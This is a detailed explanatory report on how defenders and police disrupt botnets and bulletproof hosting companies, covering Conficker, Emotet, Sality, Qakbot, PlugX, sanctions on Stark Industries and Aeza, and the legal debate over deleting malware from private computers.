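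The weakness of this method is that anyone who reverse-engineers the malware can also calculate future lists. Researchers did this soon after each of the first two versions appeared and began registering the domain names before the operators could.

*Conficker Summary and Review* (Piscitello, 2010), written for ICANN, the organisation that coordinates the domain name system, recounts the effort against Conficker. Conficker's first version generated 250 domain names a day under five top-level domains (endings such as .com), and the second, in December, generated 250 a day under eight. A company called Support Intelligence was soon registering 500 names a day at its own expense. According to Microsoft's *The story of Conficker* (2009), registering that many cost thousands of dollars a day, with no end in sight.

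In February 2009 ICANN agreed to waive its fees, and the registries themselves began to block the names. This was manageable because only three companies ran the five top-level domains used by Conficker's first version. China's registry, whose cooperation had seemed doubtful, agreed quickly. The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a study for the US Department of Homeland Security, reports that by February 12 the defenders had registered every name for the next ten days.

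Within weeks, researchers found a new version that would generate 50,000 domain names a day from April 1. Piscitello counts 110 top-level domains in the new version, and the Rendon Group counts 116. Most belonged to individual countries, so the defenders had less than three weeks to persuade registries in more than 100 countries to help. ICANN found that some of its contact details for them were wrong. The vast majority of registries eventually cooperated, but some refused to block anything without a court order, which is a serious problem when the list changes every day.

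Each bot tried only 500 of the 50,000 names, or 1 percent. If the defenders missed a single name and the operators registered it, a given bot would therefore have about a 1 percent chance of trying it that day. If this happened every day for 30 days, and the bots chose their names at random, the chance that a bot made contact at least once would be

1 − 0.99^30 ≈ 26 percent.

In the earlier versions, every bot tried all 250 names, so one missed name could be used to reach every infected computer that was online. The new version made missing a name much more likely, but each missed name could be used to reach fewer of them.

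The harmful mistakes involved the older lists. On March 10 and 17 the defenders failed to register two domain names, so more of the older bots upgraded themselves. Nearly a million computers eventually moved to the new version, which could also pass updates directly from one bot to another. In April the operators used it to install a fake antivirus program, which close to a million people paid for.

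Conficker never carried out the large attacks that researchers had feared. The working group's members think their greatest success was keeping the operators from controlling most of the botnet. That may be why the attacks never came, but the operators may instead have been scared off by the attention the worm drew.

### Nearly a million computers left over

The working group saw the millions of computers that stayed infected as its greatest failure. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) uses sinkhole records from February 2009 to September 2014 to study how fast owners cleaned up their computers. Nearly a million were still infected after six years.

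The sinkhole records IP addresses rather than computers, and providers reassign addresses at different rates. A German customer's address typically changed every 24 hours, while a Dutch customer might keep one for months. Counting addresses over a week would have made Germany look far worse than it was. The researchers instead used the average number of addresses seen per hour, which misses computers that are switched off but allows fairer comparisons.

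In most of the 62 countries they studied, infections kept growing until around the end of 2010, almost two years after the defenders had started blocking names, because the worm could spread without its operators. After the peak, the number of infected computers fell roughly according to

bots(t) = H × e^(−γ(t − p)),

where H is the number at the peak, p is the week of the peak and γ is the weekly rate of decline. The median γ was 0.009. After 52 weeks this leaves e^(−0.468), or about 63 percent, of the infected computers, a decline of 37 percent a year. At that rate it takes about a year and a half to halve the number. The slowest countries managed 23 percent a year and the fastest more than 50.

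Several countries had set up national centres to help internet providers notify customers and clean their machines. Asghari and colleagues found no sign that these countries did better (p = 0.54). This is strong evidence against a large effect, but the comparison could easily have missed a modest one because it included only a handful of such countries. Staff at the German centre also said that much of the country's work on Conficker had happened before the centre opened.

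Providers may have decided that a botnet without an operator wasn't worth calling customers about. That looks like a mistake, because a computer that nobody has cleaned is likely to have the same weaknesses when another criminal attacks it. About 15 percent of the IP addresses infected with GameOver Zeus, which was much more dangerous malware, also appeared in Conficker's sinkhole. Comparing the records day by day, which reduces errors from changing addresses, still showed an overlap of 6 percent.

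### Emotet, 2021

Emotet's operators infected computers through email attachments and sold access to other criminals, who installed ransomware or stole bank details. Eurojust's *World’s most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* (2021) reports that the botnet used several hundred servers around the world.

In the last week of January 2021, police took over that infrastructure from the inside. They had gained access to some of the second- and third-layer servers, where they replaced Emotet's update file with their own. The bots downloaded it as a routine update. The new file replaced Emotet's encryption keys and list of servers with ones belonging to the police, so the bots contacted police servers instead of the criminals'. The police servers logged each bot's address and passed nothing on. This was more durable than redirecting a domain name, because the infected computer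 no longer had the addresses of its old operators' servers.

The new file reached American computers slowly. Investigators had found about 1.6 million infected machines worldwide, more than 45,000 of them in the United States. By February 19, according to Newman, only about 2,000 American computers had received the file, while thousands had not. Those 2,000 were less than 5 percent of the 45,000, though some of the 45,000 had probably already been cleaned or retired. A computer had to be on and contact the right server to get the file. By then the FBI was applying for its fourth warrant, because each warrant covered at most 14 days.

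Computers without the file still had the old server list, so investigators also targeted the hacked web servers on it. The FBI notified more than 20 American hosting providers and authorities in more than 50 countries, according to the US Department of Justice's *Emotet Botnet Disrupted in International Cyber Operation*. Dutch police had found a database of stolen passwords and set up a website where people could check whether their email address was in it.

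The police had set the file to uninstall Emotet on April 25, and SecurityWeek's *Uninstall Command Completes Emotet Botnet Cleanup Operation* puts the number of computers affected at roughly a million. The file did not remove anything that other criminals had already installed through Emotet, such as ransomware.

Emotet came back in mid-November 2021. The Record's *Emotet botnet returns after law enforcement mass-uninstall operation* reports that another botnet, TrickBot, began installing Emotet on computers it already controlled. Duncan's *Emotet Returns* (2021) reports new infected emails on November 15. According to G DATA's *Announcement of 17. November 2021* (2021), the old botnet was apparently gone for good, so the operators had to start again with TrickBot's machines.

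They could do this because they still had their skills, software and business partners. Trend Micro's *Bruised but Not Broken* cites researchers who think that the Conti ransomware group, a former customer, played a large part in the return. TrickBot had also survived a takedown in 2020. Its operators started to rebuild within weeks, according to Dark Reading's *In the Fight Against Cybercrime, Takedowns Are Only Temporary*.

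Black Lotus Labs' *What Global Network Visibility Reveals* (2022) counted about 130,000 Emotet bots in 179 countries by March 2022. That is about 8 percent of the earlier count of 1.6 million, although the two counts cover periods of different lengths. Two years of police work had led to ten months without Emotet, then at least several more with a much smaller version. This was probably worth the effort, given that the earlier botnet had caused hundreds of millions of dollars in damage.

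### Operation Endgame and Lumma Stealer

Police have since turned to repeated takedowns. Operation Endgame brings together police forces and more than 30 public and private partners to target malware that gives ransomware gangs their first access to a network. In the first round, in May 2024, police took down more than 100 servers and seized over 2,000 domains. A second round a year later hit about 300 servers and 650 domains. A third, in November 2025, hit more than 1,000 servers but only about 20 domains.

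The latest round came in November 2026. Otto (2026), in *International operation dismantles malware networks, exposes 6.4 million stolen credentials*, reports that police in nine countries seized 235 servers and 257 domains. The numbers depended heavily on how each piece of malware worked. CastleRAT, which gives criminals remote control of a computer, accounted for 120 servers and 39 domains. Gootloader, which spreads through fake legal documents on hacked websites, accounted for 14 servers and 218 domains, and police also cleaned 681 of the websites. A count of seized servers or domains is therefore a poor measure of how badly an operation hurt the criminals.

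The same round took down 102 servers of StealC, which steals passwords. Police had already seized StealC servers in June 2026. Either its operators rebuilt within five months or the first seizure missed many servers, and the announcement doesn't make clear which. It is too early to know whether any of the three will recover from the November round.

In May 2025 Microsoft and its partners seized or blocked about 2,300 domains used by Lumma Stealer, another password-stealing program. Microsoft had found nearly 400,000 Windows computers infected with it in two months. The operators were rebuilding within days, and by the summer Lumma was again infecting computers at close to its earlier rate.

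Writing for the anti-spam organisation Spamhaus, Arnold (2026) reports in *Botnet Spotlight* that Latrodectus, a target of Endgame's second round, made a similar comeback. Arnold expects the arrest of the alleged developer of another program, VenomRAT, to have a more lasting effect. The number of active command servers fell by 43 percent at Amazon and by 76 percent at Huawei in the second half of 2025, but it rose at several other hosting companies. Arnold therefore expects the servers to move rather than disappear.

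Some takedowns do last. The Necurs botnet, which had gone quiet and returned before, largely disappeared after Microsoft and the security company Bitsight led an operation against it in March 2020. Defenders of takedowns also cite benefits besides shutting down botnets. Richard Boscovich, a Microsoft lawyer, lists the removal of malware from computers, public awareness and better cooperation with the police.

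David Monnier of the security firm Team Cymru suggests a more demanding test. He argues that even a temporary takedown is worthwhile if it takes defenders less time than the criminals need to recover. The Emotet takedown might fail that test because it took two years to prepare, but repeated operations could pass if investigators can reuse their partnerships and legal methods. Nobody seems to have published how many hours either side spent.

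### Damage to bystanders

Seizing a domain name can also cut off people who have nothing to do with the botnet. Some of Conficker's random names already belonged to real websites, so the defenders had to research each match before the day the bots would contact it. They wrongly shut down a few legitimate sites and promptly restored them after the owners complained. Some analysts told the Rendon Group that China had taken over already registered names without checking them first.

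A takedown can also interfere with other defenders' work. Nadji and colleagues found that Microsoft's Zeus takedown took domain names away from another organisation's sinkhole, so that organisation could observe fewer of the infected computers. Microsoft had also begun redirecting names before the date in the court order, including some that the order didn't list.

The best-known case of collateral damage is No-IP, an American company that gives customers a fixed name for a computer whose address keeps changing. Customers used the service to reach home servers and security cameras, but criminals also used it to hide command servers. In June 2014 Microsoft persuaded a US court, without No-IP present, to give it control of more than 20 of the company's domains. Microsoft planned to block the malicious names and let the others through, as it had with 3322.org. But Microsoft's servers failed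 to handle the traffic properly, and No-IP said that millions of its customers' names stopped working. Microsoft returned the domains within days and later settled with the company.

A narrower order would have spared most of those customers but might have missed more of the criminals' domain names. Nadji and colleagues estimated that, for the Zeus botnet, seizing every domain name that shared a server with it would have caught nearly all the suspicious names, but only about 3 percent of the names seized would have been suspicious.

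## Peer-to-peer botnets and removing malware from infected machines

Bots in a peer-to-peer botnet can get their instructions from one another, so seizing servers and domain names doesn't take the botnet away from its operator. Defenders have cut infected computers off from the operators of several such botnets by tampering with the links between the bots, but this leaves the malware on the computers. In other operations, police have also deleted the malware, usually without asking the computers' owners first.

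### Why seizing servers fails

Each bot in a peer-to-peer botnet stores the addresses of some other infected machines in a peer list. The operator sends a new instruction to a few bots, which pass it to the bots they are in contact with, and so on through the network. The operator can join from anywhere, and no single machine is essential.

Suppose each bot lists 50 others, and police somehow take 90 percent of the infected machines offline at random. The chance that a remaining bot has lost all 50 of its contacts is

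0.9^50 ≈ 0.5 percent.

Nearly all the remaining bots could still receive orders, and a bot with one working contact can get more addresses from it. The numbers are invented, but in practice police could never get near 90 percent, because the machines belong to ordinary people in many countries.

In practice, some machines in a peer-to-peer botnet matter somewhat more than others. Most home and office computers sit behind a firewall or a shared router, so outside machines can't contact them directly. Bots on these computers depend on "super peers", infected machines that anyone on the internet can reach. Super peers are a weak point, but they still belong to other people, and there may be thousands of them.

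Defenders therefore target the peer lists. They join the network posing as infected machines and replace the real addresses in the bots' lists with those of sinkholes. Once a bot's list contains only sinkholes, the operator's instructions can't reach it. An operator can make this harder but probably can't prevent it, since the network has to admit newly infected machines and defenders can take apart any copy of the malware to see how it joins.

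Defenders who join the network can't necessarily control its bots, however. Bots often check a file's digital signature before running it, and only the operator has the secret key needed to produce a valid one.

### GameOver Zeus, 2014

GameOver Zeus stole online banking details, and criminals also used it to install CryptoLocker, a program that encrypted people's files for ransom. The operation to disrupt GameOver Zeus began on May 30, 2014. *GameOver* (2014), by CrowdStrike, a security company that took part, describes the months of technical analysis, investigation and legal work beforehand. A US court authorised the operation through a temporary restraining order.

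Besides altering the peer lists, the defenders had to block the 1,000 new domain names that the bots generated each week as a backup. Conficker used a similar method.

Six weeks later, the US Department of Justice told the court that all or nearly all of the active infected computers were contacting only the government's substitute server, and that the number of infected computers had fallen by 31 percent. By then, CryptoLocker had also stopped working.

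By then, however, researchers had found a new version of the malware that had no peer-to-peer network and relied on generated domain names, now 1,000 a day. Before the operation, between 25,000 and 100,000 bots a day had contacted one security company's sinkhole. The number dropped sharply afterwards, then rose to almost 10,000 in July.

The operators may have decided that the peer-to-peer design no longer protected them, or they may have wanted something quick to build. Either way, they had lost the old botnet and had to start infecting computers again. They were free to do so because US prosecutors had charged the alleged leader, Evgeniy Bogachev, but could not arrest him in Russia.

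### Sality, 2003 to 2026

Sality began in 2003 as a virus that attached itself to program files and spread when people copied those files between computers. CrowdStrike's *Who is Salty Spider (Sality)?* dates the first peer-to-peer version to 2008. Two peer-to-peer Sality networks were still running in August 2026. They had the same operator and shared much of their code but couldn't communicate with each other.

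The malware's only function was to download and run other malware. For the last eight years this was mostly EggJagger, a program that detects when a user copies a cryptocurrency address and replaces it with the operator's, so that the operator receives the payment. CrowdStrike's *Peer Pressure* (2026) estimates that the operator stole at least $150,000 this way. The operator could also turn the botnet to other uses at short notice. On February 25, 2022, the day after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the bots flooded a Ukrainian web forum where people were discussing the attack on Kharkiv.

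CrowdStrike and its partners disrupted both networks on August 31, 2026. Every 40 minutes, each bot checked whether the super peers on its list were online and dropped any that repeatedly failed to respond. The defenders manipulated this check to make bots discard the real super peers, then added their own sinkholes to the lists. They started with the super peers, which they could contact directly. Most infected machines were behind firewalls, so the defenders had to wait for them to contact a sinkhole, which then cleared their lists.

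Some bots already had instructions to download malware from particular web addresses. The last lists the operator sent out contained nine such addresses, which authorities worked to take down at the same time. The Department of Justice's *Sality Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown* reports that American agencies seized domains in the United States while police in Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania acted against others in Europe.

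The operation cut off more than 15,000 machines. Nobody has published how long this took, but with a check every 40 minutes, it probably took hours rather than days for most computers that were switched on.

News reports gave much larger numbers. *International Operation Disrupts Sality P2P Botnet* (Muncaster, 2026) cites Europol, the EU's police agency, for a peak of more than one million infected machines and a total of 11 million IP addresses over two decades. *Dogged Russia-based botnet dismantled after 23-year run* (Kapko, 2026) reports the second figure as 11 million infected devices, which is very likely too high because one computer can have many addresses over the years. If the peak figure is right, Sality had already shrunk by about 98 percent before the takedown, presumably because people cleaned or replaced their computers.

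### Why it took more than twenty years

According to CrowdStrike, Sality lasted so long because it had no central server to seize and because the virus kept infecting new files without any effort from the operator. In *Sality, one of the longest-running botnets, finally gets disrupted*, Martin (2026) cites a CrowdStrike researcher who called the Sality operation the company's hardest botnet takeover so far and said that it took a lot of reverse engineering.

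These reasons don't fully explain the delay. Defenders had already manipulated peer lists to disrupt GameOver Zeus in 2014 and Kelihos in 2017. Sality was in one way an easier target, because its bots accepted any publicly reachable machine that responded correctly as a peer. Defenders used this weakness in 2026, but it had existed for years because the operator couldn't fix it by releasing a better version. A new version would have competed with the old one for the same files and split the botnet.

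Sality was probably a low priority as well. Its only known theft was $150,000, while the Department of Justice attributes hundreds of millions of dollars in damage to Qakbot, a botnet that police took down in 2023.

Europol had supported work against Sality since 2017, so the preparation lasted up to nine years, though it may not have been continuous. In the final weeks, the partners held weekly calls to coordinate across countries.

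### What is left of Sality

CircleID's *International Operation Disrupts Sality Botnet After More Than Two Decades* reports that the operation stopped new malware from reaching infected computers but didn't remove the malware already on them. EggJagger can replace cryptocurrency addresses without new commands, so the operator may still be receiving stolen payments. Infected files can also still spread the virus.

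CrowdStrike probably could not have sent Sality's bots an uninstaller, even with legal permission, because the bots verified signatures on the files they received. The Shadowserver Foundation, a nonprofit that tracks infected machines, is instead working with internet providers and national response teams to notify the owners. This could take years, as it did with Conficker.

There seem to be no public reports of Sality's return as of early December 2026. This is only weak evidence that it's gone for good, since three months is a short time and most of the news coverage dates from the first days of September. Kapko reports that CrowdStrike considers the botnet irrecoverable. Martin is more cautious, noting that police have arrested nobody and that the operator could try to rebuild.

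The operator probably cannot recover the old network while the defenders keep their sinkholes running. If the defenders stopped, the operator could presumably use the same technique in reverse on machines that accept outside connections, and would still have the key for signing files. Building a new botnet would be slower, but the August operation does not prevent it.

### The warrant rule in the United States

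American police need a warrant to delete malware from someone's computer without the owner's consent. Before December 2016, under Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure, a federal magistrate judge could generally approve searches only in the judge's own district. Investigators who wanted to act on a nationwide botnet might have needed dozens of warrants, because the United States has 94 federal districts.

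An amendment, Rule 41(b)(6), now lets one judge approve remote access to computers in other districts if someone has used technology to conceal where the computer is, or if the investigation concerns illegal damage to computers in five or more districts. Almost any large botnet meets the second condition. Investigators must make reasonable efforts to give the owner a copy of the warrant, but they can do this afterwards.

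The rule allows agents to search a computer and to "seize or copy" information on it, but it doesn't mention deletion. Prosecutors have treated removing malware as a kind of seizure, and judges have approved warrants on that basis.

The rule also does not give American agents authority over computers abroad. Other countries have to consent or act under their own laws, which differ on whether police may change a victim's computer at all.

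### Qakbot, 2023

Qakbot infected computers mainly through email and gave ransomware gangs access to them. Its bots received commands from servers, so investigators could use the same route to send their own. According to the Department of Justice's *Qakbot Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown*, the FBI redirected the botnet's traffic through servers it controlled, which instructed infected computers in the United States and elsewhere to download an uninstaller. Authorities from seven countries took part in the operation and announced it on August 29, 2023. Police in Europe had used a similar method on Emotet two years earlier.

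The usual figure for Qakbot, 700,000 computers, is the number infected, not the number cleaned. Shadowserver's *News & Insights* explains that it comes from the criminals' database, which covered July 2019 to August 2023. Many of those machines must have been cleaned, replaced or switched off by the time of the operation. There doesn't seem to be a public count of how many received the uninstaller.

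The uninstaller removed only what Qakbot's operators had put on a computer. KEYT, a Californian television station, reported that the tool left any other malware in place. This limit matters because Qakbot was mainly used to let in other malware.

An FBI official quoted by the Department of Justice said that Qakbot's alleged leader, Rustam Gallyamov, turned to other methods of supplying malware to ransomware gangs after losing the botnet. *Operation ENDGAME Targets Initial Access Malware* (Riehle, 2025) lists Qakbot among the programs that police targeted again in May 2025.

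### PlugX, 2024 and 2025

PlugX gives an attacker remote control of a Windows computer. Hackers working for the Chinese government used a version that spread on USB drives, and it kept spreading after they stopped using one of its command servers. In September 2023 the French security company Sekoia took over that server's address for seven dollars. Over six months, machines at about 2.5 million IP addresses in 170 countries tried to contact it.

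PlugX had a built-in command to delete itself, and whoever controlled the server could send it. Sekoia worked with the French authorities, who started removing PlugX in July 2024. Sekoia also offered the method to other governments, leaving each to decide whether its law allowed the deletion.

The FBI tested the command that deletes PlugX before using it in the United States. It obtained nine warrants, the first in August 2024, and the last expired on January 3, 2025. By then it had deleted the malware from 4,258 American computers and networks. Nine consecutive warrants at the 14-day maximum that applied to Emotet would cover 126 days, which fits those dates. The FBI probably needed so many because it could clean computers only when they were switched on and contacted the server.

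The command didn't clean infected USB drives, so someone who plugged one in could infect the computer again.

### Gootloader and SocGholish, 2026

The most recent American case, part of the November 2026 round of Operation Endgame, targeted Gootloader, malware spread through hacked websites built with WordPress, a popular program for running sites. The Department of Justice's *Gootloader Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* (2026) reports that agents removed Gootloader from more than 100 servers with court authorisation. Police cleaned a total of 681 websites across all the countries involved. The two figures could overlap, because a single server can hold many websites.

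Laurente-Ticong (2026) reports in *FBI Links 1,000+ Hacked WordPress Sites to Ransomware* that the FBI found more than 1,000 hacked sites. If the 681 all came from that group, about a third of them were still infected. The operation also targeted websites rather than their visitors. Gootloader had infected at least 25,000 computers since 2018, and Shadowserver is helping to notify the owners of those still infected.

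The Netherlands had joined an even larger clean-up in June, which targeted SocGholish. This malware also spread through hacked WordPress sites, by showing visitors fake software updates. Malwarebytes' *Nearly 15,000 infected websites cleaned in SocGholish crackdown* (2026) says that police cleaned 14,971 sites, and that Dutch authorities used their legal hacking powers to remove malware and hidden access points. Investigators also found exposed login details for around 1.4 million WordPress sites, which criminals could use to hack sites again unless the owners changed their passwords.

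| Operation | Number cleaned | Limits by country | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qakbot, August 2023 | No public count | Uninstaller went to the United States and other countries | Other malware on the same computers |
| PlugX, August 2024 to January 2025 | 4,258 computers and networks | United States only; other countries ran their own clean-ups | Infected USB drives |
| SocGholish, June 2026 | 14,971 websites | No breakdown in the announcement | Exposed passwords |
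| Gootloader, November 2026 | 681 websites | American agents cleaned more than 100 servers | Some hacked websites, visitors' infected computers |

### Should police change private computers without consent?

Senator Ron Wyden and several digital rights groups opposed the 2016 change to Rule 41. Wyden warned that a single warrant could let the government hack thousands or millions of computers, most of them belonging to crime victims. The owners cannot object in advance, because only the government appears before the judge and the warrants usually stay secret until the operation is over. In the Gootloader case, a court unsealed the warrants the week of the announcement.

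A faulty deletion could crash a computer that had worked well enough with the malware on it. Police can't know what every infected machine does, and some may be in hospitals or factories. If courts accept that deleting a file is a seizure, prosecutors might also later ask to install security updates or remove software that is merely risky.

Defenders of these operations reply that criminals have already altered the computer without consent, and that most owners would want the malware gone if they knew about it. An infected machine also harms other people. The usual alternative, notifying the owner, is very slow, as the Conficker clean-up showed. The FBI has also kept its deletions narrow. Its Qakbot uninstaller, for example, did not remove other malware.

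This reply is convincing for a case like PlugX, in which the FBI used a tested command that the malware already contained and nobody has publicly reported any damage. Damage may have gone unreported, though, because an owner who didn't know that the FBI had changed a computer would be unlikely to blame the FBI if it crashed. The reply is less convincing when police install new software, which could conflict with other programs in ways they can't test for on every machine.

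Notifying owners before the deletion would answer part of the objection. But police often have only an IP address and have to reach the owner through an internet provider, and a public warning would give the operators time to move their bots elsewhere. If the operators have abandoned the botnet or already lost control of it, a warning no longer carries that risk, and police could reasonably give owners a few weeks' notice and a way to opt out.

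Leaving the malware in place doesn't fully avoid the problem of consent. When CrowdStrike emptied Sality's peer lists, it changed data on more than 15,000 of other people's computers. The change was very small and affected only the malware's own records, but the owners hadn't agreed to it, and their computers were still infected afterwards.

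## Cutting off bulletproof hosting companies

Bulletproof hosting companies rent servers to botnet operators, ransomware gangs and other criminals, and ignore complaints about criminal use. One such firm, Virtualine, boasted in a forum post that it had "ignored more abuse than your last three therapists" (quoted in Martin, 2026, *FBI seizes 'bulletproof' hosting site accused of facilitating child abuse, money laundering*).

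A bulletproof hosting company may have thousands of customers, so cutting it off could disrupt many criminal operations at once. Networks can refuse to carry its traffic, governments can sanction it, and police can seize its machines and arrest its operators.

### What a bulletproof host needs

A hosting company needs computers, a building with power and cooling, internet addresses and a connection to the rest of the internet. It can rent all of these. Many hosts rent racks, the metal cabinets that hold servers, in someone else's data center.

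IP addresses come from regional registries. RIPE NCC, the registry for Europe and the Middle East, allocates them in blocks to its members, who can transfer a block to another company or lease it out. Because the registries have almost run out of IPv4 addresses, the market for these blocks is large, and most of it is legal. Whoever controls a block can have a different autonomous system announce it, so a server can keep its address when the company that supposedly runs it changes.

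A bulletproof host connects to the internet through upstream carriers, larger networks that carry its traffic for a fee. If every carrier refuses to do so, the host's servers keep running but nobody outside can reach them, much like most of Egypt's networks in 2011.

Bulletproof hosts often spread these contracts over several shell companies. According to Recorded Future's *One Step Ahead* (2025), two Moldovan brothers ran both PQ.Hosting and Stark Industries, which was registered in Britain in February 2022 and was mainly a front for PQ.Hosting. Virtualine had at least five other names. A complaint or a sanction usually names one company, while the servers, addresses and customers may belong to another.

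### MaxiDed's accounts

Dutch and Thai police shut down the bulletproof host MaxiDed in May 2018 and seized its records, which covered more than seven years. *Platforms in Everything* (Noroozian, Koenders et al., 2019) uses these records to study how the business worked. The researchers could check them against a wiretap that had run for over two years before the raid.

MaxiDed had no autonomous system or address blocks of its own. It ran an online marketplace where 14 outside merchants offered servers they rented from legitimate hosting companies. The merchants marked up the price and stated which kinds of abuse they would allow, and MaxiDed took 20 percent of each sale. Customers didn't know the merchants existed. Some services were too risky to advertise, but when a researcher posed as a customer and asked in a live chat for a server to control a botnet, MaxiDed's staff offered several.

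About 308,000 accounts had registered, many of them apparently fake, but only 6,782 customers paid for a server. The markup for servers that allowed abuse was smaller than people in the security industry had assumed. The median physical server cost $146 a month if it allowed abuse and $95 if it didn't, a markup of 54 percent. For virtual servers, which share a physical machine, the markup was 40 percent. Only the riskiest packages were much more expensive, at about three and a half times the price of a server that allowed no abuse.

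These prices were low partly because customers paid in advance and got no refund if the legitimate host shut the server down. Customers with the riskiest activities typically rented for a month at a time and treated servers as disposable. When such a server went offline early, the customer typically lost only six days of paid use. Even in the category with the most shutdowns, 77 percent of the servers lasted until the end of the lease.

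MaxiDed took in about $3.4 million over the whole period and paid out $3.1 million, which left about $280,000 before wages, offices and equipment. Noroozian and colleagues conclude that even a small rise in costs might have made the business unsustainable. On these figures, a 9 percent rise would have wiped out that margin.

MaxiDed's owners also ran DepFile, a file-sharing service that distributed child sexual abuse material, among other things. DepFile earned them almost $4.4 million and left about $400,000 in MaxiDed server fees unpaid. MaxiDed lost more than $300,000 in 2017 but stayed open, probably because DepFile needed the servers. Higher costs are less likely to close a host that supports a more profitable crime than one that has to make money on its own.

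### When carriers refuse the traffic

The earliest bulletproof hosts ran their own networks. McColo, a company in San Jose, California, housed command servers for several of the largest spam botnets. It depended on two carriers for its internet connection, which would have put it in the same group as Syria in Jim Cowie's ranking of countries by number of foreign connections.

The journalist Brian Krebs spent about four months collecting evidence against McColo and sent it to the company's two internet carriers, which both cut it off on November 11, 2008. They didn't need a court order, because a carrier can end a contract with a customer who breaks its terms. Spam worldwide fell by about half almost immediately, and some security companies reported a larger drop.

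Four days later McColo got a new connection through another carrier for a few hours. The operators of one botnet, Rustock, used the time to copy data to servers in Russia and redirect their bots. The data was still there to copy because nobody had seized McColo's machines. The operators of the Srizbi botnet also regained control later that month, after FireEye stopped registering the botnet's domain names. Spam began to climb within days of the cut and returned to its old level after about four months.

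In March 2010 carriers cut off Troyak, a network that connected several bulletproof hosts to the internet. The hosts' customers included criminals who used Zeus, a program that steals bank logins. About a quarter of the Zeus command servers that researchers were tracking went offline. Troyak found other carriers within days, and many of the servers came back.

Both cuts were quick because the target had few carriers and was easy to identify. Noroozian and colleagues explain that defenders learned to look for autonomous systems with unusually high levels of abuse, and that bulletproof hosts responded by spreading their customers across other companies' networks. MaxiDed's merchants used 394 legitimate hosts. Fifteen of these held half of the servers sold for abuse, so pressure on those fifteen would have inconvenienced the merchants, but they had hundreds of others to use.

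The legitimate hosts may not have known who was using their servers. The researchers checked the public ownership records for a sample of MaxiDed's addresses. For 76 percent of the addresses, the records gave no sign that anyone other than the legitimate host was using them, and no record mentioned MaxiDed.

A host with only one carrier can also be hard to cut off if the carrier is willing to protect it. After the European Union sanctioned Stark Industries, much of its business moved to a Dutch company, WorkTitans. According to KrebsOnSecurity (2026), the news site that Krebs now runs, WorkTitans was connected only through the Dutch provider MIRhosting, whose owner also helped control WorkTitans. The networks serving MIRhosting could have refused its traffic, but that would also have disconnected all of MIRhosting's other customers.

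### Sanctions

Sanctions make it illegal for people and companies in the sanctioning country to do business with the host, so in theory carriers, data centers and payment companies should refuse to serve it. Sanctions can also be used against a host in Russia, where Western police can't seize anything. But they apply to named companies and people, and a host can set up a new company in days.

The US Treasury sanctioned Aeza, a Russian hosting company, on July 1, 2025. About three weeks later, many of Aeza's IP addresses began moving to a network run by Hypercore, a company registered in Britain. The American and British governments sanctioned Hypercore as a front for Aeza in November, more than three months after the move began. Qurium's *Sanctioned, Still Connected* found that the supply chain behind Aeza's infrastructure had survived.

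Stark Industries started moving before the EU had even acted. Recorded Future reconstructed the changes from RIPE NCC's public records.

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| March 13 | UFO Hosting, a new Russian company, registers with RIPE NCC |
| April 13 | Stark transfers a group of address blocks to UFO Hosting |
| May 8 | Moldovan media report, from a leaked document, that the EU plans to sanction Stark's founders |
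| May 13 | PQ Hosting Plus, another new company, registers with RIPE NCC and soon takes over Stark's autonomous system |
| May 20 | The EU sanctions Stark and the two brothers |
| May 29 | PQ.Hosting announces that its business now belongs to THE.Hosting, which WorkTitans controls |
| June 24 | THE.Hosting gets its own autonomous system |

RIPE NCC is based in Amsterdam and has to obey EU sanctions, so it freezes a sanctioned company's registrations to prevent their transfer. A freeze on Stark's registrations would have come five weeks after the company transferred IP address blocks to UFO Hosting. The EU also did not sanction PQ.Hosting itself.

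MIRhosting's owner, Andrey Nesterenko, told KrebsOnSecurity that the move to THE.Hosting was not meant to evade sanctions, because the hardware and customers had passed to WorkTitans before the sanctions appeared. The early date is weak support for this, since anyone trying to evade sanctions would want to move before they took effect. The first transfers came before the press leak, so they might have had an ordinary business reason, but the company's name change nine days after the EU's decision is harder to explain that way. Recorded Future considers the sanctions largely ineffective and found no lasting disruption to the service.

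Attackers apparently kept using the network. The Dutch newspaper de Volkskrant reviewed data from the week of Denmark's local elections in November 2025 and reported that pro-Russian attackers had used WorkTitans and MIRhosting more than any other networks against Danish government bodies. MIRhosting replied that it had seen no unusual traffic that week.

In November 2025 the United States, Britain and Australia sanctioned Media Land, a host in St. Petersburg that had served several ransomware gangs. KrebsOnSecurity (2019) had reported that Media Land's alleged owner, Alexander Volosovik, nicknamed "Yalishanda", had run one of the most popular bulletproof hosts for at least a decade.

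American prosecutors also charged Volosovik and two associates with computer fraud, wire fraud and money laundering, as KYMA's *Three Russian nationals indicted on cybercrime charges* (2026) reports. Richland Source's *Russian natives indicted in Ohio court for international cybercrimes* (2026) puts the losses of victims in 21 states and several other countries at $62 million. The court kept the 2024 indictment sealed until July 2026. Secrecy can help police catch suspects who travel abroad, but these three were still in Russia, which rarely extradites anyone to the United States. Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how much of Media Land's service stopped after the sanctions.

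### Seizing machines and arresting operators

The sanctions on Stark did eventually give Dutch investigators grounds for a criminal case. On May 18, 2026, almost a year after the EU's decision, the Dutch financial crime agency FIOD arrested Nesterenko and Youssef Zinad, the director of WorkTitans, on suspicion of violating sanctions law. Investigators searched three business premises and two data centers, in Dronten and Schiphol-Rijk, and seized more than 800 servers. THE.Hosting told its customers that the data on the seized machines could not be recovered. Nesterenko denies the allegations.

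Some reports confuse this raid with one in November 2025, in which Dutch police seized about 250 servers in The Hague and Zoetermeer and took thousands of virtual servers offline. That operation targeted an unrelated company, which reporters identified as CrazyRDP. The police said the company had come up in more than 80 investigations since 2022.

An earlier Dutch raid left its target less time to prepare. In February 2025 the United States, Britain and Australia sanctioned Zservers, a Russian host that had rented servers to the ransomware gang LockBit. The same week, Dutch police took 127 of its servers in Amsterdam offline after investigating for more than a year. Stark, by contrast, had weeks of warning before the EU sanctioned it and nearly a year afterwards to rearrange its business. Governments that plan to sanction a host and take its servers offline should probably do both at about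 the same time.

The best-known seizure is that of CyberBunker, which ran servers in a former military bunker in the German town of Traben-Trarbach. Its customers included Wall Street Market, one of the largest online drug markets. In September 2019, after an investigation of nearly five years, the government sent more than 600 police officers, who got past the bunker's thick walls and fences and seized around 400 servers. Other officers arrested some of CyberBunker's staff at a local restaurant.

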